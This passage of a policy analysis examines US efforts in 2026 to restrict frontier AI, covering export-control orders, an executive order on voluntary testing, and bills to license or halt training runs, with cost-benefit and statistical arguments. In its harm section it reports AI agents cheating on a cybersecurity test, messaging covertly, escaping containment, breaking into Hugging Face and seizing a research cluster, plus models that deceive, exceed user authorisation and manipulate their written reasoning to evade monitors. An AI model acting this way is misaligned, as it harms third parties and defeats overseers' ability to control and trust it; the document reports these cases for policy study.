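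Kessler's answer is stronger for section 744.22(b), which mentions neither an interagency study nor public comment, than for section 4817. Section 4817 allows interim controls, including by "informing a person that a license is required", but only for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out the interagency process. The natural reading is that the agencies identify a technology before Commerce sends letters about it. Commerce might reply that an interim control is useless if it has to wait for a long study. The order ended before the courts had much chance to settle the point.

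Section 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, is limited to use by the military intelligence services of named countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A model could reach those services through a customer in a friendly country, so a wide order might be justified. But the department would need evidence about that route to explain why a British hospital or an Indian engineer at Anthropic needed a licence. Officials must also start by presuming that they will refuse the application, which made the order closer to a ban than most licensing requirements are.

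Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked for the missing evidence on 18 June. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks for the factual basis for the risk and the technical tests behind it. It also asks whether other models, including open-weight ones, have the same ability, whether officials gave Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what would lead them to lift the order. A regulator with good answers could have at least summarised them without revealing how to get around the safeguards.

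### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The two extensions also controlled different things. The Diffusion Rule covered weights, which a developer can send abroad as a file. Most of Anthropic's foreign customers send questions to a server and get answers back, without ever receiving the weights.

Reddie describes this as exporting a capability while the technology itself stays in the United States. Many developers therefore argue that the rules should focus on users, not on the company running the model. Officials increasingly see access itself as a transfer, since a foreign intelligence service that can use a model to find software flaws may not need its weights. Hoefer notes that the export regulations are clear about sending a file but apply "awkwardly" to a model that responds in real time.

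The letter of 26 June mentioned deemed exports, which suggests that Commerce took the wider view. If that view is right, the department could require a licence for foreign access to almost any commercial model on a US server, without a new law. That requirement could also affect training indirectly, because a developer that needed a licence before its foreign researchers could use its best model might have to reorganise work on the next one. But export law would give officials no clear power to stop a training run conducted only by Americans, however dangerous it was.

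### An order that disclaims licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary testing scheme described earlier. The scheme has no compute threshold. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners.

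The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the government's later actions a stark contradiction of this promise. However, the wording only stops officials from using the order itself as authority for a licence. It does not forbid them to use other laws, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department's letter relied on export law, so it did not breach the text, though a developer reading the order on 2 June would hardly have expected such a letter.

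Just Security, a legal analysis site, argues that the President could not have created mandatory licensing by executive order without authority from a statute. That makes the reach of export law matter more, since that is the statutory authority the administration has used.

### The argument over "de facto licensing"

On the day Commerce eased its order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company said it was limiting the release at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had planned open access. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch in early July.

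Critics from different political camps see these events as a licensing system without a law. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendlier to the technology industry, calls the executive order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Kessler gave the critics some support when he testified that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's voluntary route.

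OpenAI could probably have legally released GPT-5.6 without asking, since no public order prevented it, but it waited. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced a competitor's models offline. These are only two cases, and OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay even without the threat. Stronger evidence would come from a developer openly declining to take part and then either releasing its model freely or receiving a letter.

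The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Park reports on the trade site Forkast that officials briefed industry leaders on 4 August and that the framework excludes open-weight models. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished, and no public text seems to have appeared since. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent, but the lack of a published text is easy to check.

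Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass or fail them. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because it prevents outsiders from telling whether officials treat competitors equally. That matters here because the Defense Department had been in a separate legal dispute with Anthropic since February. The June order may have been unrelated to that dispute, but published criteria would have made this easier to show.

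The Congressional Research Service says that the scheme, if it really is voluntary, may miss a developer that refuses to join, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. So the present arrangement could put too much pressure on companies that fear the government and still fail to restrain one that doesn't.

### Can an urgent threat wait for the evidence?

The best defence of the June letter is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Hoefer, who does not take the government's side, accepts that nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread. If officials must first prove that a model gives adversaries something new, the capability may spread before they can prove it.

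He contrasts two ways of deciding when to restrict a model. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask what the model adds to the tools an adversary already has. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restriction, even if other models share it. The first approach leads to fewer restrictions but requires detailed knowledge of competing models around the world. The second is easier to administer and could cover nearly every frontier model. The Diffusion Rule's exemption followed the first approach, as did Anthropic's defence, whose main point was that other models could find the same flaws.

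A very short restriction can be reasonable on weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown costs $20 million a day and would prevent $5 billion of harm if a warning is correct. A three-day shutdown costs $60 million, so it is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 1.2% chance of being correct. An 18-day shutdown costs $360 million, so the chance must be above 7.2%, assuming the extra days prevent no further harm. Officials should also know more by the eighteenth day. The standard of proof for an emergency order should therefore rise the longer the order lasts.

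The defence is less convincing for some features of this order. By Anthropic's account, the government had helped test Fable 5 for weeks before the launch, so it already had some evidence about the model on 12 June. The letter had no end date and stayed in force until the department chose to replace it. The shutdown also took a tool away from people who use such models to fix software flaws, which could have increased the risk of attacks. If the later framework excludes open-weight models, it leaves out the releases that are hardest to reverse.

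A later review could supply much of what was missing. The reviewers would need the dated evidence officials held when they signed the letter, so that later discoveries could not be used to justify the decision. Testers could run the task that alarmed officials on other models that were public on 12 June. If those models did just as well, the order had denied an adversary little. The reviewers could also compare the safeguards before and after the shutdown, and ask customers what harm losing access had done them. They could not observe what attackers would have done during those 18 days, but a real improvement in the safeguards would be good evidence that the order had achieved something.

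People with security clearance could do this work and publish a summary. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but wants that power to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Bills in Congress would replace current practice with a statute. A statute could, for instance, make an emergency order expire after 14 days unless officials filed written reasons and test results, and require the full interagency study for any longer restriction.

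Section 4817 provides a modest form of review by requiring the Commerce Secretary to report to eight congressional committees, at least every 180 days, on actions taken under the section. If the June letter was such an action, as the department claimed by citing the section, a report covering it was due by 9 December 2026. The statute neither requires the report to be public nor specifies how much evidence it must contain.

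## Proposals in Congress to license AI training

No federal law clearly lets officials stop an American company from training a model in the United States. Some members of Congress want to make the largest training runs illegal without permission, while others would let developers train until the government shows that a model is dangerous.

### Where the idea came from

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing as one of several ways to enforce safety standards. They would use it only where evidence suggests that an activity could cause large-scale harm and other rules appear inadequate. They argued that frontier models might meet this test because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to control how people use a released model, and copies can spread quickly.

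"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, did not consider any model then in use dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, but argued that regulators should assume the next generation might be. It suggested a very large amount of training compute as an initial test for identifying such models, and admitted that its definition was too imprecise for a law. Its 24 listed authors include Sara Hooker, who argued against compute thresholds a year later, though being listed did not mean endorsing every claim.

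In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the general idea into a procedure based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning a run above a large compute threshold would apply for a "training authorization". The developer would describe the model and the timetable, forecast how the model's abilities would develop, and prove that it had taken the agreed security measures. While the model trained under supervision, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The model could go on the market only after meeting every requirement.

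Officials have no finished model to test before training, and this design partly solves that problem. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints during the run. If a model is halfway through training and already has the abilities that the developer forecast for the end, officials learn that the forecast was wrong while they can still stop the run.

The procedure depends on tests that nobody had in 2024. Its main challenges include listing every requirement and finding experiments that reliably test each one. The compute threshold also might not exempt safe models. *Certified Safe* therefore urges agencies, companies and researchers to improve their tests before approval regulation begins.

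It supports its choice of aviation as a model by noting that only two people had died on US commercial flights since 2010. That figure is weaker evidence for certification than it seems because it leaves out the 346 people who died on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, but the deaths weren't counted because foreign airlines were operating the flights.

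### S. 2938: compulsory tests before any licence

Hawley and Blumenthal later introduced a more cautious bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part, and nobody could deploy such a system without complying.

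A company would have to take part once it takes steps to start a training run, because that makes it a covered developer. The department could then ask for its code, data and design during training, but the company would not need to wait for the department's answer before starting.

S. 2938 also would not require a full licence to release a model. A developer complies by participating and handing over what the department requests, and the bill does not make release depend on the test results. A company could cooperate fully, receive a report describing serious dangers and still release the model. The department could delay release mainly by continuing to request material, since a developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

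The bill lets officials test a model without first finding that it is dangerous, but it calls for evidence before Congress adopts a stricter regime. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that draws on the test data, and must update it every year. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, the first plan would be based on about nine months of testing.

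This sequence resembles a sunrise review, except that the bill, read literally, requires the Secretary to recommend "licensing requirements", not to decide whether any are needed. The plan must cover the models' abilities and risks, but it need not cover the fourth and fifth of the five questions, which are the cost to developers and how much harm a licence would prevent.

The test data could also be hard to interpret. The programme would measure how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control. The bill's definition of loss of control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which most models sometimes do, often harmlessly. Testers would therefore have to grade incidents by severity to make the totals meaningful. California's definition of a critical incident, by contrast, proved too narrow.

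Changing the threshold would be difficult. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution and the President signed it or Congress overrode a veto. Elected politicians would therefore make the decision, as in California. If they did nothing, the threshold would stay at 10^26 for the programme's seven years, and the programme would then end unless Congress renewed it. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would be about 16,000 times larger after seven years.

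### H.R. 10538: a pause, then permission

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 in the House, would pause advanced AI development, then allow it under a licence. The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, as described by Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

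The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the one in S. 2938 and the same as the EU's. The EU requires developers that cross it to notify the Commission, but this proposal would require American developers to stop. It is uncertain even roughly how many projects the pause would affect, because Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would pass 10^25 varied so widely.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The article mentions approval only for deployment, so the charter seems to be the main control on training.

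A charter, such as a bank charter, usually authorises a company rather than a single product. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for regulating AI also relies on charters. Officials can attach conditions to a charter and revoke it if the company breaks them. But like other rules aimed at the developer, a charter does not by itself determine which training runs may start.

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department's secretary would have total authority to define "advanced" AI and could adjust the threshold as the technology changed. This would be much faster than the joint resolution in S. 2938. But it would let one official decide which companies needed permission to work, and Wilkins doesn't mention any requirement for the secretary to present evidence before lowering the threshold.

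None of the published accounts mention officials having to find a danger before the pause or the charter requirement applies. Congress would in effect make that finding itself by passing the bill. The sponsors rely mainly on this summer's incidents as evidence. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists one of them, the break-in at Hugging Face, among the sponsors' reasons.

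The pause would end when the government was ready, regardless of what anyone had learned about the models. Congress has kept extending the spaceflight moratorium while it waits for the industry to be ready. That delay kept the regulator from protecting passengers, whereas a delay here would keep companies from training. A later Congress that disliked AI could also prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department.

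### A ban that depends on a definition

H.R. 10538 would permanently ban superintelligence, whatever evidence a developer offered. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed the definition within three weeks of announcing the bill. On 3 September, the definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". By 23 September, a system had to exceed human abilities across most domains, according to their press release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The earlier wording might have covered models already on sale.

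Both versions also ban a system capable of disempowering humanity, even if it does not surpass people in most fields. S. 2938, which would only provide for the study of superintelligence, defines it more narrowly. A system must have human-level ability, work autonomously for long periods, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

Roll Call reports that H.R. 10538 also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because researchers have already caught models deceiving people in tests. A literal ban on models that can deceive could make much of the present industry illegal, while a duty to watch for deception would be fairly easy to meet.

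A developer cannot know in advance whether a finished model will outperform people in most fields, but the penalties for a violation are severe. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and courts could dissolve a company. Wilkins adds that employees could be barred from the industry for ten years. Cautious companies would probably stop well below that level of ability, which may be what the sponsors want.

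### Stopping a model only when it is dangerous

Other proposals would let developers train unless the government has a reason to intervene. The FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and let officials issue emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk.

The AI Kill Switch Act relies more on such orders. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey these orders.

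The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Commerce Department, by contrast, did not involve other agencies before its June letter to Anthropic.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill that would let a judge halt a model. The government would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures but does not require the risk to be imminent.

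Homeland Security could probably act faster than a court. But going to court would require officials to present their evidence to someone outside the administration and would give the developer a chance to answer it. The unexplained June letter gave Anthropic an obvious reason to want that protection, but other developers would benefit from it too.

The judge would also have to decide how likely the harm must be. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of causing $1.2 billion in damage, and another has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion. A judge who required the harm to be more likely than not would let both models run, even though the expected damage is $5 billion from the second, compared with $600 million from the first. The draft would need to set a standard for the probability of harm as well as its size.

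Requiring an imminent risk causes a different problem for training. A run can last for months, and the worst danger may appear only near the end or after release. Officials could seldom show on the first day that harm was imminent, even if they had good reason to expect it later. Emergency orders are better suited to a model that has already started to misbehave, but they do little about stolen or published copies, which the developer can no longer switch off.

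### Who loses when nobody can tell

The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

| Proposal | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10538, during the pause | No showing is enough | Training remains illegal |
| H.R. 10538, after the pause | The company must satisfy the department | The company cannot build or deploy advanced AI |
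| S. 2938 | The developer must take part in testing | The developer may train and release |
| FRONTIER Act | Officials must identify an imminent catastrophic risk | Training continues |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security must judge that a system could cause catastrophic harm | The model keeps running |
| Anthropic's draft | The government must persuade a judge of an imminent risk above a set size | The model keeps running |

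Suppose developers plan 20 large runs, and officials can establish that ten are safe and two are dangerous but cannot tell about the other eight. A licensing requirement would hold up all eight, while emergency orders would let them go ahead. If one of the eight is dangerous, licensing prevents the harm it would cause but also delays seven harmless runs. The delay has no benefit if all eight are harmless.

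One argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have most of the evidence. *Certified Safe* makes this point in favour of approval regulation, which obliges a company to share what it knows. An official who must prove danger before acting still has to get the information from the company, which is presumably why the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act require incident reports.

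But if the new department required a full safety case, which OpenAI still treats as an aspiration, developers might be unable to get licenses, and the pause could in effect continue. The department could avoid this by asking for evidence that developers can already provide, such as proof that their computing clusters are isolated.

### The sponsors' case

According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let companies build more advanced systems when their own leaders "acknowledge they are losing control". He compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic. These comparisons describe the size of the harm, H, but give little evidence of its probability or of how much of it a licence would prevent.

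Casar objected to relying on voluntary commitments that companies base on their own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". That is too strong, because space companies largely set their own standards for passenger safety, though not for the safety of the public on the ground.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. An OpenAI safety researcher endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times, and a Google DeepMind engineer called an "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of the present course. Sunrise reviewers distrust insiders who would gain from a licence, but these employees would more likely lose work or income from a pause, so their testimony deserves some weight. But it is the opinion of people who chose to speak, and it does not show what most of their colleagues think.

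### The case against requiring permission

Opponents point first to the benefits that a pause would forgo. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower prices for families (ITIF, 2026). He was responding to the announcement of the bill, which its sponsors had not yet introduced. These lost benefits belong in C, the cost of a licence. They would be much larger during a pause on all advanced development than under a licence that officials usually granted within weeks.

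President Trump sees AI as a race with China, and has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If a foreign developer would soon build the same system anyway, stopping an American one would prevent less harm, so r would be lower. Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a compulsory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the pause would not depend on them. The race argument is weaker for accidents during training, because a US pause would prevent accidents in US laboratories whatever China did.

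Some groups that worry about superintelligence are not convinced either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

Another objection is that licences protect the companies that can afford them. A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, stated that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". If an application cost $10 million, it would add about 14% to the cost of a 10^26 run at the chip prices Heim and Koessler used, but would more than double the cost of a 10^25 run. The lower threshold in H.R. 10538 would therefore be harder on small developers. If established companies could keep selling existing models during the pause, they would also be protected from new competitors until it ended.

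The government might also lack the people to run a licensing system. H.R. 10538 would create a new department, which would have to hire scarce specialists from the industry it regulated. S. 2938 would use an existing department with experience of classified work and spread the task over several years. That seems the safer way to build expertise, though 90 days is very little time to set up tests for the world's most capable models.

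Sanders also objects to letting technology executives "write their own rules", and developers have helped shape proposals of both kinds. *Certified Safe* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among public supporters of approval regulation in 2023. Anthropic's draft would instead make the government prove the danger. A company can gain from a strict licence that its competitors cannot afford, or from a weak rule that rarely applies. Whichever way a proposal assigns the burden of proof, legislators should therefore judge it by its text and ask who would pay for it.

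### After the midterm elections

None of these proposals appears to have become law by December 2026. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day Hawley introduced it. The bill had two cosponsors, one from each party. H.R. 10538 has been before the House since September, and the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act have been there since July. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Jayapal framework and Anthropic's draft are proposals for legislation.

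The November elections improved the prospects of H.R. 10538. Sanders and Casar had wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won back Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and Wilkins reports that the incoming Democratic majority is keen to regulate the industry. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda "on day one". But Wilkins is unsure whether more moderate Democrats will support the bill. Lieu has criticised Republicans for letting the industry "run wild", but the AI Kill Switch Act, which he sponsors, would leave training legal by default.

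The President told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", so he would probably veto a licensing bill even if a majority in Congress united behind it. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses. A compulsory training licence therefore looks unlikely before his term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind or an accident changes the votes in Congress.

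Bills that have not passed expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors must reintroduce them in the new Congress, where they will start again in committee. The sponsors can change the text before then. Hawley and Blumenthal could revise their bill to let the Energy Secretary conclude that no licence is needed. Sanders and Casar could revise theirs to say what evidence would end the pause and what the new department would have to show before it lowered the threshold.

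## What a regulator would have to show before licensing AI training

Suppose Congress let an agency require a licence for every training run above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in S. 2938 and the state laws, but only after the agency had made its case in public. The agency would have to answer the five questions. After the events of 2026, it would have far better evidence of harm than anyone had a year earlier, but still almost no evidence that licensing reduces that harm.

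### Harm: what happened before release

On 12 May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an AI agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet even though its developers had tried to prevent it. In July, agents running on one of the models from that period broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates.

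The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. They had been looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, but the break-in did not improve their scores. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

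Three facts in OpenAI's account support regulating development as well as release. First, the model was for internal research, so a release licence would never have applied to it. Second, cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, so at least some of the problem began in training. Third, there was time to act, because an internal team had noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. However, the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate.

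These facts support supervising a run more than they support requiring permission before it starts. An official deciding in April would have seen none of the warnings, but one with access to the logs could have seen several by late May.

Other problems appeared before release. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. In September another OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra that month. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic's models also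 attacked other companies during tests.

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. They make one route to catastrophe more believable, because models escaped the environments meant to contain them. But they do not show how often an escape would lead to mass harm. Nor can anyone outside the companies calculate how often such incidents happen, because outsiders don't know how many comparable runs went well.

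The July breach also happened with many safeguards switched off. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A sceptic could fairly say that the breach supports requiring safeguards during testing, which a regulator could do without a licensing scheme.

The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover the warnings in May. Fortune (2026) reports that it covered only 7 to 13 July, an even shorter period than Mission Local reported. An agency making the case for a licence would need the full record from May onwards and similar records from other developers.

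### Trigger: does 10^26 pick out the right runs?

Officials can use training compute to decide which runs to examine, but it is a poor guide to which large models are most dangerous. A fixed threshold also catches fewer of the dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

To defend 10^26 as a licensing threshold, the agency would have to show that runs above it produce dangerous abilities or serious incidents more often than runs below it. The July breach does not help much, because OpenAI compares the model's scale to GPT-5.6 Sol's without giving the model's training compute. The agency would need compute figures and incident reports for runs above and below the threshold.

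OpenAI proposed a different trigger on 30 November 2026, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, so using it would remove the first of the three steps from compute to risk and leave the other two.

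A perplexity threshold would also be harder to check than a compute threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that different laboratories' perplexity figures are difficult to compare and that they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek trade site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A licensing authority could ask for perplexity alongside compute, but it should not let a developer's own perplexity figure determine whether the developer needs a licence.

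### How much proof is enough?

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left open how much evidence is enough. Bommasani and colleagues answered partly by accepting more kinds of evidence and asking for disclosure rules that would produce more of it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. It points to the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for more evidence helped industries delay regulation. It argues that AI regulation should first aim to find and study the risks.

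Their warning applies especially to AI because the companies hold most of the evidence. If missing evidence counts against a new rule, a developer that opposes the rule has a reason to withhold what it knows. But almost any frightening scenario would meet a very low standard, and established developers might describe such scenarios to keep out competitors, as trade associations do in sunrise reviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the same dilemma, which also motivated California's SB 53.

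Casper and colleagues make a good case for acting before the evidence is complete, but not yet for requiring a licence. The rules that would best serve their first aim are mostly less strict than licensing, such as notification, incident reporting and access for outside researchers. Bommasani and colleagues recommended many of the same measures. The harder disagreement is about how to handle dangerous training runs while that evidence is being gathered.

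The standard of proof for each question could depend on how easily the agency could get the evidence. Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented disaster, so a plausible mechanism supported by near misses should be enough. But the agency can find out within a year or two whether its staff can spot faults in a training plan and how long their reviews take. If it has not tried to find out, the uncertainty should count against the agency.

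### The break-even risk

The cost-benefit rule given earlier, p × r × H > C, shows how low the probability of disaster could be if p and C now refer to a single run. All the figures here are invented. Let the cost C be $50 million, the loss H $100 billion and r, the share a licence averts, 20%. The licence then averts $20 billion for every disaster that would otherwise have happened, so the break-even probability is

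p = $50 million / $20 billion = 0.25%.

Above that, or one disaster in 400 runs, the licence is worth its cost.

The break-even risk depends on every figure. If a slow agency raised the cost to $500 million, the break-even risk would be 2.5%. It would also be 2.5% if the cost stayed at $50 million but weak reviewers averted only 2% of the loss. If only the loss changed, to $1 trillion, the break-even risk would be 0.025%. The agency should publish a range for each figure and say which ranges are wide enough to change its decision.

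Other industries have official limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to an annual risk of death above one in 10,000. Engineers can estimate such risks from tested components and long experience. Estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues would let them inform a decision but not determine it. They also note that a fixed limit could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. The 0.25% figure is likewise useful for seeing what an argument depends on, but it would be a bad limit to require applicants to meet.

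### What thirty runs without a disaster would prove

Opponents of a licence could reply that developers have already trained many large models without a catastrophe. The method used earlier for NASA's crew limit shows how much that proves. If each run carries the same independent risk p, the highest risk still compatible with n runs without a disaster, at 95% confidence, is the p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

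For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty runs without a disaster therefore show only that the risk is below about 10% per run, which is 40 times the break-even risk of 0.25%. Developers would need about 3/0.0025 = 1,200 such runs to show that the risk is below 0.25%.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies and expected each company capable of frontier runs to do only one or two a year. Ten companies doing two runs a year each would need 60 years to complete that many runs. Large runs are probably more frequent now, but even at 100 a year it would take 12 years. The agency could not prove the opposite from the same record either, because a run would usually end without a disaster whether p is 0.01% or 1%.

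The calculation also assumes that all the runs carry the same risk, which is unlikely when each generation of models is more capable than the last. Suppose there have been three generations of ten runs each, and the risk per run doubled with each generation. If p is the risk for the newest generation, the older ones had risks of p/2 and p/4, so their runs are weaker evidence about p. Thirty runs without a disaster would then put an upper limit on p of only about 16%. If the risk doubled again, the limit for the next generation would be about 32%. If a model suddenly gained a new ability, the earlier record could be almost irrelevant.

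It may also become harder to tell whether a run was safe. Developers watch for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Pachocki warned that this method is becoming less effective, because advanced models can manipulate what they write and sometimes complete complicated tasks without writing any reasoning (Fortune, 2026). So the absence of alarms in a recent run may be weaker evidence of safety than it was in an older run.

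Near misses can provide more information than the absence of disasters. The agency could split the risk in two:

p = probability of a serious escape × probability that an escape becomes a disaster.

If 3 runs in 30 led to a serious escape, the first factor would be about 10%, and the licence would break even if one escape in 40 became a disaster. These figures are also invented. Incident reports could supply the first factor, but the second would still be a judgement. The split leaves out disasters that involve no escape during training, such as someone stealing the model or misusing it after release.

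### Gap: why lighter rules might not be enough

Current rules apply mainly to models that companies release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its duties under California's law and the EU's AI Act, applies its risk assessments to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. The company's own rules once had a similar gap. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but required them during development only for models that reached "Critical" capability.

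OpenAI filled part of this gap itself after July. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. But no law stops OpenAI from relaxing this requirement or obliges its competitors to adopt it. OpenAI makes a similar argument, saying that it paused training in September despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

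That is a good reason to make safeguards compulsory. The agency would still have to explain why it should license each run rather than require isolation, monitoring and incident reports, and then inspect. Belfield imagines regulators requiring more as the risks grow: first notice of a run, then a risk assessment, and eventually approval in advance, which governments already require for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

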